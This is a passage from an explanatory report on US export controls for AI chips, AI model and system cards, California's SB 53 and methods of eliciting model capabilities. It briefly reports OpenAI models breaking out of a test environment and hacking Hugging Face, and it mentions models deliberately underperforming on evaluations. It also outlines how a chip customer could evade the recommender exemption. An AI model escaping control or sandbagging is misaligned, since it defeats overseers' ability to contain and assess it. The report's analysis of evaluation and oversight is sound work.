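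The phrase "specially designed", which appears throughout the general export regulations, determines whether many parts, accessories and pieces of software share the class of the controlled product they belong to. Under the first step of its definition, an item is specially designed if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance, or if it is a part or accessory for use in or with a controlled item. Because this covers so much, a second step releases some items, including ordinary screws, washers and springs, and any part with the same function, performance and fit as one used in an uncontrolled product already in production.

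A company can also free a part by showing that it developed the part for general use, or for both controlled and uncontrolled products. It must support this with documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. So purpose matters here, but only as the company recorded it during development. If a company developed a circuit board for a controlled radar and ten years later began to call it a "general-purpose signal board", the new name wouldn't change the board's class. The EU's definition of intended purpose has no such time limit, so a chatbot vendor can change its system's class by rewriting its documents.

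End-use controls go further and can require a licence for almost anything, however slow or simple, if the exporter knows it is for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, and officials can infer it when an exporter deliberately avoids finding out.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

For years, these controls depended largely on where a chip went and who received it, not on who used it over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A company in Shanghai that couldn't import 2,000 H100s could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

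The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will review applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

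BIS calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage. The new name doesn't affect which chips the rule covers. An H200 has the same TPP under either name, and applying the rule doesn't require judging whether a chip is superintelligent. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies to items under 3A090 (except separate high-bandwidth memory), computers containing those items (under the related entry 4A090), and associated software and technology.

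"Significant" also has a numerical definition, an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 of them, a small cluster by the standards of the largest AI companies. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the cluster would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, slightly below the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

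The limit is low enough to matter, but a customer willing to take longer could still do a lot of computation below it. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. The company reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on that cluster. On 757 H200s, just under the limit, it would take about five months if the chips were equally efficient. The limit also applies to computing speed, regardless of how long the chips run. On the numbers alone, a customer using 800 H200s for a day would exceed it, while one using 700 for a year would not, despite getting more than 300 times as much computation.

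A customer might try to split its rental among several sites, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Because the definition concerns how the sites operate, giving each one a separate name and lease shouldn't prevent them from being counted together. The definition fits the risk reasonably well, because a developer that wants to train one model across two sites has to link them. A company that only wants to run a finished model can put a copy in each of several unlinked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the counting method to be a main subject of the public comments due by 19 January.

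The rule also covers a change of use after the original sale. If a data centre operator bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it wasn't a party to the first export. Some operators may already have legal problems over earlier arrangements, because the rule includes statements about their legality that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

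An operator mostly has to find out who its customer is. BIS requires "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. Shell companies can make ownership hard to trace, but company registers, bank records and contracts give outsiders evidence to examine. The same rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if they file monthly reports.

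### Who checks that a recommender is a recommender?

One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. The licence requirement for data centres doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which predict the products, videos or posts a person will want to see next. BIS gives the systems used by online shops and social media companies as examples, and says they are exempt because these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. Its summary of the rule includes no technical test for telling a recommender from anything else.

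The reason is debatable. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that advanced models could support, and social media recommenders decide which posts millions of people see. BIS may have meant only that a recommender can't design a weapon or break into a computer network, which is fair. It may also have wanted to avoid restricting ordinary commerce.

Verifying the claimed use is a bigger problem. Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 3,000 H200s in Malaysia, about four times the limit, and tells the data centre it will use them to recommend shoes. A laboratory could confirm the chips' specifications but not whether the company is telling the truth, because the same chips can train a language model.

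The operator could start by looking at the customer's business. A retailer with 300 million shoppers plausibly needs a large recommender, while a two-year-old company with no shop doesn't. This would expose crude lies, but it wouldn't help with the most likely customers. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation systems for its video apps and develops the Doubao family of language models. A company like that could truthfully describe one part of its business and use the chips for the other.

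The operator could learn more from electricity and network records, which it can collect without reading the customer's data. A system that answers shoppers' requests is busy when shoppers are awake, while training a large language model usually keeps chips near full load day and night for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. But companies have to train recommenders too, and newer recommenders increasingly use the transformer, the architecture behind language models, so the two kinds of training can look alike. A customer that knew what the operator was watching for could also slow down its training or add misleading traffic.

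Inspecting the software and data would settle most cases. An engineer could recognise a recommender in an afternoon, because it learns from clicks and purchases and outputs a ranked list of items. The customer would probably refuse, since its recommender is among its most valuable trade secrets, and encryption may prevent the operator from looking without permission. An independent inspector bound to secrecy could do it, but would have to return, because a chip's TPP stays the same while a customer can change overnight what a rented chip is doing.

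Mixed use would be harder still. Suppose the retailer uses 2,300 of its chips for recommendations and 700 for a language model. If exempt work doesn't count towards the limit, the remaining 700 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 11 million, and the operator needs no licence. The retailer could switch another 1,000 chips to the language model each night, when few people are shopping, and exceed the limit only when a check was unlikely. An operator could prevent this by fixing in advance which machines may do which work and logging every job.

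The knowledge standard gives operators a reason to heed obvious warning signs, because an operator that ignores them can't use ignorance as a defense. It gives them less reason to look for subtler signs, especially when the customer is paying for 3,000 chips. The exemption had been in force for little more than two weeks by early December 2026, so there is no record of how operators or BIS apply it. BIS could make the exemption easier to check by requiring separate machines and job logs for exempt work, or could at least ask for regular reports, as it already does from American companies in the five countries. Without something like that, a customer can claim an exception to the measured limit of 12 million based on its own description of itself.

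### The control on model weights

BIS also briefly had a rule for models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added an entry, 4E091, for model weights. Weights make up most of a model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. About 29,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed would take 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

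The control applied only to unpublished weights. Published weights were exempt whatever their size, since anyone could already download them. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its weights, but that would have made them available to everyone the rule was meant to keep them from. BIS also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open one. Stated purpose played no part, so calling a model a writing assistant wouldn't have exempted it.

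Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general date for compliance. BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Nobody therefore knows whether developers would have counted their operations accurately, or whether BIS could have caught one that reported 9 × 10²⁵ for a model that had taken more. For 18 months the rule stayed in the regulations without effect, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts of it were still valid. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, but not all:

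| Provision from January 2025 | Status since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Rescinded. Licences are again required for earlier groups of countries, including China, and now for the five countries with a high risk of diversion |
| Control on model weights (4E091) | Rescinded |
| Licence exception for Advanced Compute Manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide reach of the rule on advanced chips made abroad with American technology | Kept |
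| Presumption that factories' advanced chips are for data centres, from the separate due-diligence rule | Kept, with fewer ways to overcome it |

BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention the January 2026 policy on the H200 and similar chips, which suggests that case-by-case review and laboratory testing continue. That policy contains a smaller control on weights. If a Chinese buyer rents out these chips, the exporter has to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The condition has no threshold, so it covers models of any size. It depends on which chips trained the model, and a file of weights doesn't normally contain reliable evidence of that.

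## How do model cards and system cards state what a model can do?

AI developers describe their models in documents that most companies call model cards or system cards. These are the nearest equivalent to a chip's data sheet, which contains figures that an independent laboratory can confirm. Early cards mainly described what a model was for and how well it did that job. The largest AI developers now also use them to report how dangerous a model's capabilities might be, and since January 2026 a California law has made some misleading statements about that danger punishable.

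### Intended and out-of-scope uses

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record, called a model card. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, when people choosing a model often had no way of knowing where it failed. Most of the card's nine sections concern evidence, such as the test data, performance measures, and separate results for groups defined by age, sex or skin type.

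The "Intended Use" section has three fields: primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Developers can define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. A card for the writing assistant might list "drafting and editing" as its intended use and "evaluating job applicants" as out of scope. A reader still wouldn't know whether the assistant can rank 400 CVs.

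*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that developers list a use as out of scope in a model card either because they didn't design the model for it or because they thought the stakes were too high. Only the first reason has much to do with capability. Some entries are so broad that they mostly shift responsibility to the user. For example, the card for Falcon-180B, an open model, lists production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope, which would be sensible advice for any model.

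The three fields are still in use. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps them in its template, though the template also calls for an explanation of the model's capabilities under intended uses.

### From a test score to a capability level

The original model card format suited models with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses to list, and its developer may worry most about uses it doesn't intend. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore adopted safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Their system cards report which level a new model has reached.

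OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is one example, covering a coding model released on 5 February 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

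No test directly measures whether a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused such harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It then matched each skill with a test.

| Test | Skill | Score | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Puzzles solved at least once in 12 attempts | About equal | About equal |
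| CVE-Bench, with real flaws in web applications | Consistency | Success on a single attempt, over three runs | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, with simulated networks | Attacks from start to finish | Scenarios solved at least once in 16 attempts | 53% (8 of 15) | 80% (12 of 15) |

Results can depend heavily on how many attempts the scoring rules allow. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one attempt, 72% for 12 and 81% for 16. Allowing many attempts makes sense when a real attacker could also keep trying, but a pass on Cyber Range doesn't mean that the model usually succeeds.

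OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary for the High level but not sufficient, because each test is easier or narrower than a real attack. The simulated networks, for instance, have no active defenders. The reasoning therefore goes like this:

1. If a model misses the pass mark on any of the three tests, OpenAI has grounds for ruling out High.
2. If it passes all three, OpenAI can't rule High out, though it hasn't shown that the model is High either.
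3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its leadership review the results with other evidence and decide.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on "operational consistency", the skill that CVE-Bench is supposed to measure. But the two models' CVE-Bench scores differ by only three percentage points, or about one challenge per run, since OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges. Either the pass mark fell in that narrow gap or the reviewers relied on something else, probably the much larger improvement on Cyber Range. OpenAI's description of the tests doesn't give the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell which.

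Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

Cards can also contain ordinary mistakes. In the text of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving a scenario called Leaked Token, but in the results table it credits GPT-5.2-Codex. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of one of its cards, which had listed a model's alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section listed it as "very low". Someone who reads only the summary could therefore get a model's risk level wrong.

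### Safeguards without proof

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High. In precautionary classification like this, a developer applies the safeguards for a level because it can't rule out that the model belongs there.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which adds protection against theft of the weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for those measures, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a virtual computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice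 cause severe biological harm.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in biology, as it had its other recent models. It also treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done before. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, OpenAI had written that the model was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High, and that it expected later models to reach it soon.

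In response to the High classification, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of attacks and tracked risky accounts. According to Fortune (2026), the company also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. Users who often needed riskier functions for defensive work had to verify their identity through a new programme, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

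Tests of dangerous capability are imprecise, which is a reason to add safeguards when the results are uncertain. Unnecessary safeguards annoy some security professionals, but a model without necessary ones might help someone attack a power grid. This precaution also gives developers less incentive to leave a question open, since they can no longer use the doubt to justify omitting safeguards.

But a precautionary label carries less information, because "High" can mean either that a model has the capability or that nobody is sure, and a reader has to check the explanation to find out which. The approach also depends on how much evidence it takes to raise a doubt. Under OpenAI's three-test rule, one low score is enough to keep a model below High, so a weak attempt at a single test could change the model's classification. In biology, OpenAI partly guards against this by counting refusals as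 successes when it compares results with its thresholds, since a model that declined to answer would otherwise appear to lack the knowledge.

OpenAI may no longer classify models in exactly this way. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke out of a test environment (*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

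### Two product names for one model

Anthropic now sells the same model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "two configurations" of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its additional safeguards prevent it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic used both names again in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are presumably also one model with different levels of safeguards.

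The two products differ in more than name, because they are separate systems built on one model and will do different things for a customer. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* explains how the earlier Fable 5 worked. Classifiers checked each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. If they flagged a prompt, the system could refuse it, or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user it had done so.

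A single card is reasonable for the underlying model's capabilities. Someone who stole the weights from either product would get the same model, and someone who got past Fable's classifiers would have much of what Mythos offers. A single card works less well for behaviour. Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is fair for most conversations, but Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5 handed over. A customer who wants to know how Fable handles a question about viruses needs results for the whole system, including how often the classifiers miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one.

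### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

In 2025 two companies put off or left out a card because of how they described a release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Critics pointed out that it was better at coding than some of OpenAI's existing models, and argued that a laboratory shouldn't be able to skip its main safety document by saying a model isn't frontier. OpenAI later defended the decision by saying that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with a model and wasn't more intelligent than o3, which had a card. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a shorter card but a less convincing one for publishing none, since a model can be less capable overall than the best one and still behave worse in some respects. OpenAI did publish some safety results for GPT-4.1 that May,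 on a web page covering several models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, it opened the model to users of its free app. Google said that experimental releases were a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch, and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the transparency commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

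I think the card for a model that anyone can use is due when people get access, whatever the company calls the release, because its purpose is to inform them of risks they are already exposed to. Google's defence holds only if a card's purpose is to document a finished product. Google's delay was short, though, and the card appeared before the model became generally available in June.

Neither company had broken a law, because no law required the cards.

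### What California's SB 53 requires

California now has such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

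AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

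| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use for each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Yes | Yes |
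| Make no such statement about compliance with the framework | No | Yes |

Developers must publish a report on a model by the time they deploy it or a substantially modified version of it, and a system card can serve as that report. A smaller frontier developer's report does not have to cover dangerous capabilities. Most of its required content matches the intended-use section of the 2019 model card.

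This law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A laboratory might break this law if it published a low score on a bioweapons test while knowing of a much higher one. Overstating a chatbot's writing skill would not break it, though it might break other laws.

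The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

SB 53 would change the arguments about the two releases in 2025. Google's word "experimental" would matter less, because a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is developing or evaluating the model. That exception plainly covers a contractor testing for flaws, but it would be hard to apply to everyone with a free app. OpenAI's phrase "not a frontier model" would depend on whether training GPT-4.1 took more than 10²⁶ operations. If it did, a modern equivalent would need a report; otherwise it wouldn't, regardless of how it compared with o3 or whether it was dangerous. OpenAI hasn't published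 the figure, so outsiders could only estimate it. The legislature seems to have noticed this difficulty, because it told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, in recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53 leaves companies much discretion. Each large developer defines its own capability thresholds and explains how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. A model that the company uses only internally needs no public report, though the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments. The Next Web reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose a July 2026 incident in which two models it was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily,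 and in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute under SB 53 was about how to read a company's own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

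Besides protection against hackers, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating triggered this requirement, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

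Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI could sensibly reserve these safeguards for models with both capabilities, since a model that can't pursue a plan for long has less chance to sabotage anything. But it applied a different standard of proof to each capability. It treated the model as capable of cyberattacks because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because the model hadn't demonstrated it. OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding about autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test and was using proxies. In the same system card,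 it described the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Those results don't prove that the model had crossed a threshold, but they make autonomy hard to rule out. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, the safeguards would probably have applied even if they required both capabilities.

The legal position is less clear. SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and its good-faith exception covers only statements, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant. If the system card's clarification was a material change, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

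Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can adopt almost any safety plan as long as they follow it and are honest about it. Because a precise framework is easier to break than a vague one, the law may also lead a cautious lawyer to advise a laboratory to make fewer firm promises.

### What the documents leave out

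*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. That drop is a poor measure of how much companies' disclosure practices changed, because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. The project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), also notes that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, half as many as the year before, so the researchers searched for the other six companies' disclosures themselves.

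The results within 2025 are more useful:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Computation used in the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

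Every company stated what people may do with its model, but few gave the evidence needed to judge its risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a product, whereas risk results could increase a company's liability. The missing overlap figures also make the capability scores less reliable, because a model that saw the questions in training may have memorised the answers. According to Stanford HAI, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, shared nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them. IBM gave the fullest documentation, scoring 95 for Granite 3.3, but it isn't among the companies whose models worry regulators most. Its Granite models are small, and one with eight billion parameters cost about $10 million to build.

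The gaps are wider for agents, which combine a model with tools that let it act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, all able to do general-purpose tasks "regardless of how they are advertised". It includes Claude Code, which Anthropic sells for programming, because Claude Code can do many other jobs by writing code. The index draws on public documents and demonstrations, not on tests of how the agents behave.

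Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. An empty field doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

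Only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so their makers can refer customers to a card that another company wrote. That card may describe the model accurately but not cover the agent. If a software company connects GPT to a customer's email, payroll and hiring records, OpenAI's test results can't show whether the product will send a salary file to the wrong person.

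## How do evaluators find out what a model can do?

The scores in a system card depend partly on how hard the testers tried. Suppose Anna and Ben each want to know whether the writing assistant can rank job applicants. Anna pastes in 400 CVs at once, asks for a ranking and gets nonsense. Ben gives the assistant a list of criteria and ten CVs at a time, and gets a sensible order. Anna's result shows only that her way of asking didn't work, since the assistant could rank applicants when Ben asked differently.

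A single genuine success proves that a model has a capability. Testers first have to rule out other explanations, such as that the model guessed the answer to a multiple-choice question, remembered it from training or tricked the grading software. After that, later failures can show that the model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the capability. If the model never succeeds, the test shows only that this particular effort didn't find the capability.

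Evaluators try to get a model to show everything it can do, which is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they obtained and the score the best possible effort would obtain. Nobody knows that best score, so nobody can measure the whole gap, but if a second effort with the same model scores higher, the gap for the first is at least the difference between the two. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". A model may also underperform deliberately, and evaluators need other methods to detect this.

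### Prompts and repeated tries

The easiest method is to reword the request. Testers might add an example of a good answer, split the task into steps or specify the format they want. This helps show whether the model can't do the task or failed only because of how the request was worded.

Small changes to a question can greatly affect how often models get it right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote the questions in groups of four that need the same skill but differ in details like names, word order or the layout of an image. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the models failed on the same question. The models failed that question in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three in only 11 of 324 tries combined. A tester who had asked only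 that question would have concluded that most of the models lacked a skill they nearly always showed on the other three.

A tester who keeps rewording a prompt until the model passes may end up hinting at the answer. Testing the final prompt on fresh questions guards against this.

Testers can also run the same prompt many times, since a language model picks its words partly at random and may succeed on one try after failing on another. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

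The same reasoning shows how little a run of failures rules out. Suppose a model fails 100 times in a row. To find the highest success rate p that is still plausible, set the chance of 100 straight failures to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

If a model fails a task in all 100 tries, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. If the true rate were above 3%, a run of 100 failures would happen less than one time in 20. When every try fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.

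At a success rate of 3% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 50 attempts is no more than 5%, testers would need about 2,920 failures in a row. OpenAI allowed 16 attempts at each scenario in its simulated networks. If all 16 failed, the upper bound on the success rate for that scenario would be about 17% per attempt.

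Testers learn less from extra tries when a model makes the same mistake every time. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, answered correctly 75% of the time with one try and at least once in four tries 85% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%. When Astra got a question wrong, it almost always got it wrong again, so a tester would have to change something other than the number of tries.

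Repeated attempts also help only a user who can recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether an attack program has opened a server, but someone with 50 different answers to a hard chemistry question may have no way to tell which is right, and checking them all might take more expertise than answering the question.

### Memory and tools

During a test, a model runs inside other software, which evaluators call a harness or scaffold. The harness controls which tools the model can use, what information it keeps from earlier steps and how it receives the results of its actions, so a bad harness can make a capable model look incapable.

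OpenAI found an example in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation runs this benchmark, which is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what went wrong. After every move, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see the moves in them.

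OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products but that the official test had left off. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, "compaction", summarises a long history instead of deleting the start of it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI prefers the higher score, but its explanation that the official test handicapped the model is convincing because its customers get both settings.

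Tools can change a result just as much. A model that can run code can test its answers, and one with a browser can look up missing information. The main drawback is the engineering time, because software that suits one model may not suit another. Testers also find it harder to compare models when each has its own harness.

### How long the model can reason

Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer. Testers can set how much, and the effect on scores depends on the task. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of mathematical question groups that it answered correctly every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. For groups about reading images, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, evidently because more reasoning does little to help a model that has misread the image.

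A model's score can depend on how much evaluators spend on computation. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. An attacker with little money might never reach the higher score, though the price of a given level of performance has since fallen quickly.

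More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's score. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% with a little and 62.7% with the maximum. A tester who had tried only the first two settings might have concluded that reasoning made the model worse.

### Removing refusals and training the model further

A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Its refusal is evidence about its propensities and safeguards, and both can fail. To find out what the model can do, a developer can train a version of it not to refuse and test that version.

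OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to testing with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that has "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". The result approximates what someone could get from the model by tricking it into helping or by stealing its weights.

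One drawback of this testing is the security risk. The developer has to create a copy of the model without one of its main safeguards, then make sure that nobody steals or misuses it. Outside testers can do little of this testing unless the developer gives them such a copy.

Refusals can also distort tests of harmless tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, which included tasks like counting objects, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries. These refusals lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

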